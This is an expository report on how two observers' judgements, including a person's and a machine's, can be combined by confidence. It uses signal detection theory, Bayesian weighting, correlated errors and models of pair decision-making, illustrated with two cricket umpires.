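# Combining two judgements by confidence, from pairs of people to a person and a machine

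## Two observers, one uncertain fact

Two observers judge the same fact, neither can be certain of it, and their answers must be combined into one. Psychologists call such a pair a dyad. Statistical theory gives rules for weighting each observer's evidence, and since 2010 experimenters have measured how closely real pairs match those rules. One member of the pair is now often a machine that outputs a score.

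Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, use an example from cricket. Two umpires, Qodrat and Jalal, watch a bowler's foot land near a line. Qodrat calls a "no ball", meaning that the foot crossed the line. Jalal sees nothing wrong. The foot is near the line for only a fraction of a second, and neither umpire gets another look.

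Suppose a camera system replaces Jalal. On the next delivery, Qodrat is pretty sure that the foot stayed behind the line, and the camera system outputs 0.7 for "over". Which answer should the pair give, and how confident should they be in it? The obvious rule is to choose the more confident answer. How well this works depends on how reliably "pretty sure" and "0.7" indicate a correct answer, which takes several measures to assess.

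### Signal and noise

Michael Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* opens with a walk on a foggy night. The walker hears what sounds like footsteps, sees a vague outline ahead, and has to decide whether somebody is there. In the theory, all of this evidence is reduced to a single number, which tends to be larger when somebody is there. The number also varies from one occasion to the next, even when the correct answer is the same, because fog, light and nerve cells all vary.

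Researchers usually assume that these numbers follow a normal distribution. Its mean, which depends on the world, is the signal, and its standard deviation, σ, is the noise. Suppose the foot lands 2 cm over the line, and Qodrat's impressions of many such deliveries average 2 cm with a σ of 4 cm. He will make the wrong call on 31% of them because his impression will fall on the wrong side of the line. A sharper umpire with a σ of 2 cm will be wrong on 16%. The distances are invented, and the percentages are this report's own calculation.

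Nobody can look into Qodrat's head and read off σ, but his calls reveal it. An experimenter could put the foot down at many known distances, many times each, and plot the share of "over" calls against the true distance. The result is an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, write it as

P(Δ) = H((Δ + b)/σ)

where Δ is the true difference (here, the distance past the line), H is the cumulative normal distribution and b is the observer's bias towards one of the two answers. At its steepest point the curve has the slope

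s = 1/(σ√(2π))

For Qodrat, the slope s is about 0.10 per centimetre, so near the line each extra centimetre adds about ten percentage points to his rate of "over" calls. For the sharper umpire, s is 0.20 (own calculation). Bias shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope, so the slope is a decent measure of sensitivity. An umpire who tends to call no-balls does not get a higher s for that reason. The experiments on pairs use the same curve, with a small difference in contrast between two displays in place of the distance in centimetres.

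### Sensitivity without a ruler

Often there is no scale of distances, only two kinds of case, such as scans with a tumour and scans without. The standard measure is then d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two means in units of the noise:

d′ = (μ_signal − μ_noise)/σ

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case where the internal number averages 0 without a signal and 2 with one, and σ is 1, so d′ is 2. An observer who answers "yes" to everything above 0.5 catches 93% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 31% of the other cases. If the same observer raises the cut-off to 1.5, the hits drop to 69% and the false alarms to 7% (own calculation). d′ is still 2, because only the observer's willingness to answer "yes" has changed.

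d′ is estimated from data as the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. In Landy's example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one, so d′ is 1.17. For two stimuli a distance Δ apart, d′ = Δ/σ = √(2π) × Δ × s, where s is the slope, so Qodrat has a d′ of 1 and the sharper umpire a d′ of 2 when telling a foot 2 cm over the line from one 2 cm behind it (own derivation).

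All of this assumes that both distributions are normal with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ otherwise varies with the observer's bias. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, does not require this assumption. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from very lax to very strict. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen case without a signal, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the assumptions behind d′ hold, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is another symbol for the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92, and a d′ of 1 to 0.76.

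AUC suits machines because computing it requires only a list of scores and the right answers. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if the camera's engineers halved every output, 0.7 would become 0.35 and the AUC would not change. Even if the camera system has an excellent AUC, then, Qodrat still doesn't know how to interpret a score of 0.7.

### Being right, and knowing when

In this literature, confidence is an observer's estimate of the probability that their answer is correct. If the camera's score is meant as the probability of "over", its score of 0.7 amounts to answering "over" with a confidence of 0.7, and a score of 0.2 would amount to answering "not over" with a confidence of 0.8.

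Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the actual frequency. For example, people who put their chance of being right at 70% should be right 70% of the time (Bang and Frith, 2017, *Making better decisions in groups*). Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an observer's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It can be measured with another AUC, in this case the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

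Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, have a nice contrived case of the one without the other. A woman answers general knowledge questions and gets 60% right. She rates every right answer as 90% likely to be correct and every wrong answer as 80% likely. Her calibration is terrible. The usual score for it is

C = (1/N) Σ N_j (f_j − c_j)²

where f_j is a confidence level she uses, c_j the share of answers at that level that were right, N_j the number of those answers and N the number of all her answers. Zero is perfect, and she gets 0.26 (own calculation). Yet her confidence separates right from wrong without a single slip.

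A man who also gets 60% right says "60%" every time. He is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones. She is a much better partner, at least for someone who has learned what her numbers mean. When she says "80", her answer is wrong, so on a question with two options the listener can take the other one. A listener can correct bad calibration by using past results to work out what each stated number has meant. Relabelling can't help with the man, because his confidence never varies.

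Real people fall between these two. They tend to be overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones, which Bang and Frith call the hard-easy effect. Metacognitive sensitivity also depends on how good the observer is at the task. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who is purely guessing cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because they got the right ones by chance.

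### One brain, two senses

Researchers studying pairs of people borrowed the idea of weighting two observers by their reliability from research on perception, where the "observers" are two senses of the same person.

In a Berkeley experiment published in 2002, four people judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional image made of dots and felt it between thumb and forefinger through a pair of force-feedback devices. The experimenters first measured each sense alone. People could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5% by touch, 4% by sight when the image was clean, and 20% by sight when the depth of the dots was most scrambled. The experimenters then tested both senses together, making the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. If people weight each sense in inverse proportion to its variance, these thresholds imply a weight for sight of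 about 0.8 with the clean image and about 0.15 with the most scrambled one (own calculation). The measured weights were close to such predictions. Judgements with both senses were also more precise than with either alone, by roughly the amount the theory predicts. The scrambling varied randomly from trial to trial, so people must have set their weights within the one second that each ridge was present. They got no feedback, and none of them noticed the mismatch between the two heights.

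Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, did much the same with sight and hearing. Their observers located brief blobs of light and brief clicks. The error was about 6 degrees for clicks and ranged from about 1 degree for the smallest blobs to about 20 for the largest and blurriest. When a small blob and a click came from slightly different places, people located the event where the blob was, which is why a ventriloquist's dummy seems to talk. With the blurriest blobs, they located it where the click was. With moderately blurry blobs, they located it near the average of the two positions.

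Combining two equally good senses with independent noise should cut the error by a factor of √2, or 1.414. Alais and Burr measured an average factor of 1.425 across six observers, using blobs that were about as hard to locate as the clicks. For most of the observers individually, the gain over their better sense was too small to be statistically significant. Alais and Burr also discuss an experiment by Battaglia and colleagues on judging depth, in which vision dominated more than the formula predicts, though they could only guess why. Fifteen years later, Alais and Burr (2019) still called the model excellent, provided the senses had first been calibrated against each other.

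### Two heads, or a head and a machine

Bahrami and colleagues asked when two people using the same sense could combine their information as well as one brain combines two senses. The arithmetic might be the same, but sight and touch meet inside one nervous system, while two people have to communicate. Qodrat cannot pass his impression of the foot, or his σ, directly to Jalal. He can make a call, choose a number on a scale, or say that he is pretty sure.

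Much of the information in an observer's impression is lost when they report their confidence. "Pretty sure" might come from a strong impression in a noisy observer or from a weaker impression in a precise one, and Jalal cannot tell which. Bang and colleagues add what they call the mapping problem. Even a person with a perfect sense of their own evidence has to decide how much of it counts as "very sure", or as a 4 out of 5, and their partner may decide differently. People can also convey confidence without words or ratings. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, partners who disagreed moved a cursor together and could feel how hard the other was pushing, though a push is still only an indirect sign of the impression behind it.

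So there is no reason to expect two people to combine information as well as one brain does, and pairs' results vary a lot. *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), the first of the modern pair experiments, found that pairs with similar sensitivity did better than their better member alone, while pairs with very different sensitivities did worse.

A machine partner changes the problem more than it solves it. The camera system can report its score to any number of decimal places, and neither shyness nor differences in vocabulary affect the report. But the score comes without a σ and may not be calibrated. The exchange is also uneven, because Qodrat can still offer only words, ratings and calls in return.

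People have tried three ways of combining the two judgements. In one, Qodrat enters his call and his confidence, the camera supplies its score, and a formula fixed in advance produces the joint answer. Someone first has to convert his confidence and the camera's score to the same units.

Or Qodrat can look at the 0.7 and make the final decision himself. This is the most common arrangement and the most demanding for him, since he has to judge both the machine's reliability and his own on the spot, every time. Participants in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* made judgements with either human or AI guidance and rated their confidence in each. Confidence like theirs is a weak basis for deciding when to overrule a machine. On a version of d′ that measures metacognitive sensitivity, where zero means that confidence carries no information about being right,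 they averaged 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance.

The remaining option is to send each delivery to either Qodrat or the camera instead of combining their judgements. Nobody then has to weigh one judgement against the other, but somebody has to know in advance which of the two is more likely to judge the foot correctly on that delivery.

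## How two pieces of evidence should be added

Suppose for now that the two observers can tell each other everything about their impressions, and that both know how noisy each of them is. The best they could do together is an upper limit for any real pair, and we can find it with a little algebra.

In the umpire example, Jalal is now the more precise, with a σ of 2 cm to Qodrat's 4 cm. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the foot always lands either 2 cm over the line or 2 cm behind it, equally often. This gives Jalal the d′ of 2 and Qodrat the d′ of 1 found earlier. An unbiased observer is right with probability Φ(d′/2), which is 84% for Jalal and 69% for Qodrat. All figures for these two umpires, here and below, are this report's own calculations.

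### Averaging two readings

Start with the question of where the foot was. On one delivery Qodrat's impression is 3 cm over the line and Jalal's is 1 cm behind it. A weighted average gives Qodrat's reading a weight w and Jalal's the rest, 1 − w. If their errors are independent, the variance of that average is

w²σ_Q² + (1 − w)²σ_J²

The best w makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives wσ_Q² = (1 − w)σ_J², and so

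w = (1/σ_Q²) / (1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_J²)

In other words, each reading gets a weight proportional to one over its variance. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, credit the rule to a 1937 paper by Cochran. They call 1/σ² the reliability of a reading; statisticians usually call it the precision. With these weights the precisions simply add:

1/σ² = 1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_J²

The precisions of the two readings add up in the ideal average, so it is always more precise than the better reading alone. People came close to this ideal when they judged a ridge by sight and touch.

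Qodrat's precision is 1/16 and Jalal's is 1/4, so their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The best estimate is 0.2 cm behind the line, with a σ of 1.79 cm.

If the umpires take a plain average of their readings instead, they get 1 cm over the line, which is the opposite call. The average has a σ of 2.24 cm, worse than Jalal's 2 cm, and would give the right call on 81% of deliveries, compared with 84% for Jalal alone. Jones (2016) warns in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* that two sources combined with poor weights can do worse than the better source alone.

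### Choosing between two answers

Umpires don't have to report a distance. They have to choose between "over" and "behind", and for that the tool is Bayes' rule, here in the form that uses odds:

P(over | x) / P(behind | x) = [P(over) / P(behind)] × [P(x | over) / P(x | behind)]

The left side is the odds after an observer has the impression x. The right side contains the odds beforehand and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this impression is if the foot was over than if it was behind.

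If the two umpires' impressions are conditionally independent, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities, as Landy and colleagues set out. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply, and their logarithms add. Conditional independence means that on deliveries where the foot was over the line, Qodrat is no more likely to be wrong when Jalal is wrong than when Jalal is right. The umpires will still agree often, because both are usually right.

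With normal noise most of the terms in the likelihood ratio cancel, and what remains is

log likelihood ratio = Δx/σ²

where x is the impression, measured from the line, and Δ is the 4 cm between the two possible positions. For Qodrat this is x/4 and for Jalal it is x. Qodrat's 3 cm over is worth +0.75 and Jalal's 1 cm behind is worth −1. The total is −0.25, which translates into a 56% chance that the foot was behind the line. The call agrees with that of the weighted average, as it must, because both methods divide each reading by its variance.

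How good is the pair over many deliveries? When the foot is over the line, an observer's log likelihood ratio averages d′²/2. When the foot is behind, it averages −d′²/2. Its variance is d′² in both cases. Adding two independent observers adds their means and their variances, so the two distributions of the total lie d₁² + d₂² apart and have a standard deviation of √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing one by the other gives the pair's sensitivity:

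d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

For the umpires, the combined d′ is √5, or 2.24, which gives an accuracy of 86.8%. A perfect exchange of information with Qodrat therefore raises Jalal's accuracy by less than three percentage points. Jones puts the gain in d′ at no more than 12% when one source is half as sensitive as the other, as with the umpires. A gain of 12% is also hard to detect. Jones estimates that a d′ measured on 50 trials often has a standard error of around 50%.

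Adding log odds also determines how confident the pair should be. Qodrat's +0.75 corresponds to 68% confidence, and an equally strong impression from Jalal, at +1, to 73%. If both are for "over", the total is 1.75 and the pair should be 85% confident, more than either umpire alone. Averaging their percentages would give about 70%, which doesn't count their agreement as extra evidence.

When two observers disagree, their numbers have opposite signs, and the sum takes the sign of the one further from zero. Choosing the more confident observer's answer (maximum confidence slating) therefore gives the same answer as the full formula, provided that both observers are calibrated and independent, the two possibilities are equally likely, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

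### When all anyone gives is a vote

Often the observers pass on only a call. Suppose an observer is right with probability a, whichever answer is true. They vote "over" with probability a when the foot was over and with probability 1 − a when it was behind. The likelihood ratio of the vote is therefore a/(1 − a), and its weight is

ln(a/(1 − a))

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives this rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability. One of its examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel. Lloyd Shapley had proved the same theorem in 1979 and then learned that it already existed in pattern recognition and automata theory.

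Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example with five voters. Two are experts who are right 90% of the time, and the other three are right 60% of the time. One expert deciding alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a vote with the right weights 92.7%. The weights are 2.20 for each expert and 0.41 for each of the others (own calculation), so the experts prevail when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Each voter's weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy, so it stays the same when the rest of the group changes.

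With only two voters, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement. Jalal's vote has a weight of 1.67 and Qodrat's has 0.81, so the pair is right 84% of the time, exactly as often as Jalal alone. The rise to 86.8% came entirely from knowing how strong each impression was on each delivery, which a bare vote doesn't show. Qodrat's vote still helps indicate how far to trust Jalal's. When the two agree, they are right 92% of the time, but when they disagree, Jalal is right only 70% of the time, so a disagreement might be a good time to look at a replay.

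The accuracy in the formula can also be the accuracy of a single vote rather than the voter's long-run average. Marshall, Brown and Radford (2017), in *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making*, interpret it this way when they apply the rule to animals that decide together, and they note that for groups of two the rule is equivalent to maximum confidence slating. They also suggest using the time a decision took, which others can observe, as a clue to its accuracy. If the quality of the evidence varies, a slower decision is more likely to be wrong.

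The curve ln(a/(1 − a)) is zero at 50% and negative below that. An adviser who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41 and is as useful as one who is right 60% of the time (own calculation), provided that everyone knows to do the opposite of what the adviser says. Weights can help without following the curve exactly, as Marshall and colleagues point out that even weights that rise in a straight line with accuracy would improve on equal votes.

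### Base rates and costs

So far the foot has been over the line half the time. In a real match no-balls are rare, and Bayes' rule has a place for that in the odds beforehand. Costs come in through the decision: the pair should call "over" if the total of the log likelihood ratios exceeds

ln[P(behind)/P(over)] + ln[cost of a false call / cost of a missed one]

Suppose one delivery in 50 is a no-ball and the two mistakes are equally bad. The threshold for calling a no-ball is then 3.89. Even if both umpires have the impression that the foot was 2 cm over the line, their evidence adds up to only 2.5. The chance of a no-ball is then about 20%, so they should let play go on. If missing a no-ball were ten times as bad as calling one wrongly, the threshold would drop to 1.59 and they should call it. Marshall and colleagues give the more natural example of a predator, since an animal that fails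 to notice one loses far more than an animal that runs when there is none.

The sum should include the base rate only once. If each umpire has already allowed for it in his confidence, adding their log odds counts it twice, so the formula has to subtract its log odds once.

Shapley and Grofman show that unequal base rates change the majority needed to win but not each voter's weight, as long as each voter is equally accurate on both kinds of case. Many voters aren't, especially when one mistake is worse than the other, because they then lean towards the safer answer. For example, the earlier observer with the low cut-off catches 93% of signals and raises a false alarm on 31% of the other cases. This observer says "yes" easily, so a "no" is stronger evidence, with a weight of −2.3 compared with 1.1 for a "yes" (own calculation).

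Pairs sometimes use a simpler rule, such as calling a no-ball whenever either umpire sees one. Qodrat and Jalal would then miss only 5% of no-balls, but they would also penalise 42% of fair deliveries. If no-balls and fair deliveries were equally likely, they would be right 77% of the time, exactly halfway between their separate accuracies. The rule makes sense when missing a no-ball is much worse than penalising a fair delivery, but it makes the pair less accurate than the better umpire alone.

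### Errors in common

Two umpires watching the same foot share the light, the distance and the batsman who walks across their view. Some earlier writers on animal groups concluded that observers of the same stimulus would make correlated observations, so pooling them wouldn't help. Marshall and colleagues reply that each individual still has its own perceptual noise. They are right about that noise, but glare affects both umpires, and the share of the total error they have in common varies between tasks.

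Let ρ be the correlation between the two observers' errors. The variance of the weighted average gains a term, 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Qσ_J, and the best weight for Qodrat becomes

w = (σ_J² − ρσ_Qσ_J) / (σ_Q² + σ_J² − 2ρσ_Qσ_J)

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, take this formula from a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining forecasts. Putting the best weight back into the variance, and writing d′ for Δ/σ, gives the pair's sensitivity (own derivation):

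d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

When ρ is zero, this is the earlier formula. The table shows the results for the two umpires as ρ rises. Its last column shows what happens if they don't notice the correlation and keep the weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Correlation of errors ρ | Best weight for Qodrat | Accuracy with the best weights | Accuracy with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 86.8% | 86.8% |
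| 0.2 | 0.14 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 86.8% | 80.9% |

A modest correlation of 0.2 removes more than half of the gain. At 0.5 the gain is gone, and Qodrat's weight is zero. In general, the weaker source's weight falls to zero when ρ equals d₂/d₁, the ratio of the weaker sensitivity to the stronger. At that point Qodrat's reading is statistically equivalent to Jalal's reading with extra noise, so it adds no information for anyone who already has Jalal's.

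When ρ is above 0.5, the weight on Qodrat's reading becomes negative. Suppose glare from a low sun pushes both umpires' readings forward, Qodrat's more than Jalal's. If Qodrat's reading is well ahead of Jalal's, the glare is probably strong, so Jalal's reading is probably too far forward as well and the best estimate lies behind it. Radchenko and colleagues give the same explanation for negative weights: when two forecasts tend to miss on the same side, the best combination can lie outside the range between them. With ρ at 0.8, readings of 5 cm over the line from Qodrat and 1 cm over from Jalal combine to a third of a centimetre behind it, so the best call is that there wasn't a no-ball, even though both umpires saw one.

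Votes can produce the same reversal. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom has been deceived and is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which one. The other two are each right with probability r. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority and do the opposite of a unanimous vote. When r is 0.9, this rule is right 82% of the time, against 81% for always following the majority (own calculation). The example is contrived, and its errors are negatively correlated, but it shows that the value of agreement depends on how the voters' errors are correlated.

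I would not expect anyone to run a cricket match on negative weights.

Negative weights are also fragile in practice. If two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.95 and one forecaster is 10% noisier than the other, the noisier one's best weight is −0.38. If that same forecaster is instead 10% less noisy, the best weight is 1.45 (own calculation). A small mistake in measuring the noise can therefore change the weight's sign. For this reason, forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this often improves on the unadjusted weights, but that zero is rarely the best cut-off. With a better cut-off, they improved unemployment forecasts from a European Central Bank survey by more than 20% over equal weights.

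For most pairs, shared errors simply make the second opinion worth less than it seems. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Two equally good umpires with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent umpires, and any number of them, all correlated at 0.5, would never be worth more than two (own derivation). If Qodrat and Jalal ignore the correlation and keep their old weights, they do worse together than Jalal does alone once ρ passes about 0.31.

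### What the observers would have to know

All of these weights depend on knowing how reliable each observer is. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call the assumption of full knowledge "very restrictive and often far from being fulfilled". A track record helps, but it takes many calls to estimate reliability precisely. Even if Jalal gets 84 of 100 calls right, his true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%, and the weight of his vote from 1.2 to 2.3.

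The two judgements also have to be on a common scale. Landy and colleagues describe this problem within one brain. The ears locate a sound relative to the head and the eyes locate an object relative to the retina, so the brain has to convert one into the other before it can average them. Qodrat and Jalal would need to exchange their estimates in centimetres along with σ, or exchange calibrated probabilities. If each reports only x/σ, as in the weighted confidence sharing (WCS) model of Bahrami and colleagues, x is weighted by 1/σ instead of the ideal 1/σ². In direct signal sharing (DSS), each reports both x and σ.

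The correlation is the hardest of the three to estimate. Jones warns against inferring it from a poor joint result, because bad weights could also produce one. The sound method is to compare the two sources' separate responses case by case. This is awkward for two senses in one person but much easier for two people, who can each answer privately before they talk. Even then, a precise estimate takes many cases. If 100 deliveries with known foot positions gave a correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.11 and 0.47. If it were 0.11, Qodrat's reading should get a weight of 0.17, close to what it would get if the errors were independent. If it were 0.47, the weight should be only 0.02, so Jalal may as well decide alone.

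## What a pair can gain when it shares only confidence

Two people discussing a split-second glimpse of a foot landing probably don't tell each other both where it seemed to land, in centimetres, and how noisy their impressions usually are. The missing information limits how accurate their joint judgement can be, however sensibly they use what they share.

### Four models of a disagreement

*Optimally interacting minds* compared four models of what two people communicate. In all four, each person first judges alone, and if they agree, the pair gives that answer. The models differ in how the pair settles a disagreement. Each model predicts the slope of the pair's psychometric function from the slopes of the two members' functions, s₁ and s₂.

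In the coin-flip model, the partners exchange only their answers and settle disagreements by chance. The pair's curve is the average of the two members' curves, so its slope is the average of their slopes.

In the behaviour and feedback model, the two people also exchange only their answers, but they find out afterwards who was right. Over many trials they learn which of them is more accurate, and from then on that person decides. The pair then does exactly as well as its better member, which is the most two people can achieve by sharing only their answers.

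In weighted confidence sharing (WCS), partners share the ratio of impression to noise, while in direct signal sharing (DSS) they share the impression and the noise separately. Sorkin, Hays and West proposed DSS for groups in 2001. For two people, DSS uses the earlier formula for independent sources, with slopes in place of d′.

The table applies the four formulas to three pairs (own calculations). The better member of each pair has a slope of 1, so the last three columns also show the collective benefit. The middle pair has the same ratio of slopes as Qodrat and Jalal.

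| Model | What the partners exchange | Slope of the pair | Slopes 1 and 0.8 | Slopes 1 and 0.5 | Slopes 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Answers | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour and feedback | Answers, then learn who is better | max(s₁, s₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| WCS | Ratio of impression to noise | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| DSS | Impression and noise | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.04 |

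Sharing the ratio rather than its two parts makes little difference for the first pair, but it determines whether the last pair gains or loses by working together. The squares of the WCS and DSS slopes differ by (s₁ − s₂)²/2 (own derivation), so this difference depends only on how unequal the partners are. Experimenters who want to tell the two models apart therefore need unequal pairs.

*Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011) offers a way to convert slopes into error rates. If the true differences are spread evenly over a wide range, an unbiased observer's share of wrong answers is proportional to σ, and so inversely proportional to the slope. Under WCS, the last pair, with a slope of 0.92, would make 9% more mistakes than its better member makes alone, while the first pair would make 21% fewer (own calculation).

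### Adding the ratios

The WCS formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let c be the true distance of the foot past the line. An umpire's impression x is normal with mean c and standard deviation σ, and he communicates

z = x/σ

This has mean c/σ and a standard deviation of 1, whoever the umpire is. The pair adds the two values and calls "over" if the total is positive. The total has mean c(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂) and, with independent noise, a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The probability of calling "over" is therefore

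P(c) = H(c(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2)

This is also a psychometric function. Since each slope is proportional to 1/σ, the pair's slope is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* expresses this result as a noise level, σ = √2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂). For Qodrat and Jalal, the noise level is 1.89 cm, between the ideal of 1.79 cm and Jalal's own 2 cm.

WCS works less well for unequal partners because dividing by σ gives both umpires' numbers the same spread. Each umpire therefore contributes 1 to the total's variance of 2, but Qodrat, who is less precise, adds only half as much signal as Jalal. The WCS weights of 1/σ are better than a plain average, which ignores σ, but not as good as the ideal weights of 1/σ².

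Writing r for the ratio of the lower slope to the higher, the collective benefit under WCS is

(1 + r)/√2

This is a straight line from 0.71, when the weaker partner sees nothing, to 1.41, when the two are equally good. It passes 1 when r = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that value of r, the pair does worse than its better member, even if both report their ratios without error.

Qodrat and Jalal are at 0.5, so they still gain a little on average, but they will misjudge some deliveries they could have got right. On the earlier delivery, Qodrat's impression was 3 cm over the line and Jalal's was 1 cm behind it, and the ideal pair called "behind". Under WCS, Qodrat sends +0.75 and Jalal sends −0.5, so the total is +0.25 and they call "over".

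With two people, the WCS rule is the same as maximum confidence slating, because the total takes the sign of the larger number.

The larger a group is, the further its expert must be ahead of the other members before the group would do better to leave the decision to the expert. Migdał and colleagues consider one expert in a group of n people, where everyone else has a slope of 1. If the group adds everyone's z, it beats the expert unless the expert's slope exceeds √n + 1. This limit is 2.41 for two people, which is the reciprocal of the 0.41 threshold, and 4 for nine people.

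### How an optimal pair can lose to one of its members

*Optimally interacting minds* describes pairs that follow WCS as "Bayes optimal", even when one member would do better alone. The term is narrow here and means that the pair makes the choice most likely to be correct given what its members have communicated, which doesn't include who is better.

Suppose Qodrat leans towards "over" as strongly as Jalal leans towards "behind", and neither knows which of them is more precise. Swapping both the umpires and their answers gives the same situation, so the odds must be even. If Qodrat is then slightly more confident than Jalal, the odds favour "over". Following the more confident umpire is therefore the best available rule. Migdał and colleagues note that this symmetry argument covers only two people. With three or more people of unequal ability, adding the ratios may not be the best way to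 combine them.

A pair with a ratio below 0.41 would do better by always following Jalal, but they would have to know that Jalal is the better umpire. If they don't know this, they could instead pick one of the two at random, which gives a slope of (s₁ + s₂)/2. The WCS slope is always √2 times as large.

*Optimally interacting minds* advises people with very different sensitivities not to collaborate and to rely on the more sensitive one. To take this advice, they would have to know who that is and roughly how large the difference is. But then they could do better still. Migdał and colleagues show that the ideal rule is to choose "over" when

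s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ ≥ 0

Each member's ratio gets a weight proportional to that member's slope, or equivalently to 1/σ. A pair that knows its slopes can therefore reach the DSS result while sharing only confidence on each delivery. With slopes of 1 and 0.3, this turns a loss of 8% into a gain of 4%. Many pairs may reasonably decide that a 4% gain isn't worth the trouble and let the better member decide.

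### The ideal for a group

The DSS model also covers groups of any size, including groups whose members make correlated errors. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the sensitivity of an ideal group of m members as

d′² = m × variance(d′)/(1 − ρ) + m × mean(d′)²/(1 + ρ(m − 1))

The mean and variance are of the members' individual d′ values, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. For two members, the formula reduces to the earlier one for correlated umpires (own derivation).

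The DSS formula includes the variance in ability because an ideal group benefits from having its ability concentrated in a few members. WCS has no such term, so a pair that shares only confidence gains nothing from having one stronger member if the average slope stays the same. Two people with slopes of 0.65 each would reach 0.92 under either model. If their slopes were 1 and 0.3, the WCS result would still be 0.92, but the DSS result would rise to 1.04 (own calculation).

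Sorkin's groups came fairly close to the ideal. Teams of 5 to 15 people looked at noisy graphical displays and decided whether a signal was present. In some conditions the square of their d′ was at least 80% of the ideal value, so d′ itself was at least 89% of its ideal. Larger teams were less efficient because each member put slightly less effort into their own display, not because the team combined its judgements badly. Sorkin calculates that in a team of 15 the resulting drop in accuracy over 100 trials would be about the same as the standard error, so the members could hardly have noticed it.

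Bahrami and colleagues find it uncomfortable that groups should do this well, because it would imply that people can communicate with each other about as faithfully as the senses communicate within one brain. But when members are similar in ability, sharing ratios is nearly as good as sharing everything, so the two sets of results may be easier to reconcile than they seem.

DSS is the upper limit for observers who each get a noisy reading, but some problems have answers that one person can prove to another. For these, Migdał and colleagues add a model called "truth wins", in which each observer on each trial either knows the answer or knows that they are guessing. Only one member has to know the answer for the pair to get it right, and the pair's slope is s₁ + s₂.

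If each umpire either knows the answer and can prove it or has to guess, Jalal must know it on 68% of deliveries to be right on 84%, and Qodrat must know it on 38% to be right on 69%. At least one of them then knows the answer on 80% of deliveries, and the pair is right on 90%, compared with 86.8% for the ideal pair with noisy impressions. Umpires can't prove anything to each other from memory, but a clear replay would let them do so.

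### When a confidence figure is enough

WCS adds ratios, whereas confidence usually means a probability. *Optimally interacting minds* connects the two by treating the probability as dependent on the ratio. Whether the partner learns more from a calibrated probability than from the ratio depends on the task. The argument that follows is this report's own, except for the ideal weights, which come from Migdał and colleagues.

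Suppose first that the foot always lands 2 cm over the line or 2 cm behind it, and both umpires know this. With Δ again the 4 cm between the two positions, an umpire's log odds split into two factors:

Δx/σ² = (Δ/σ) × (x/σ) = d′ × z

A calibrated umpire's log odds are his ratio, z, multiplied by his sensitivity. If Qodrat and Jalal both have a z of 0.75, Qodrat should be 68% confident and Jalal, who is more sensitive, 82%. Their confidence therefore reflects the difference in σ, which z alone does not. When the umpires add their log odds, each z gets its ideal weight, and the pair reaches the DSS result without either of them reporting σ.

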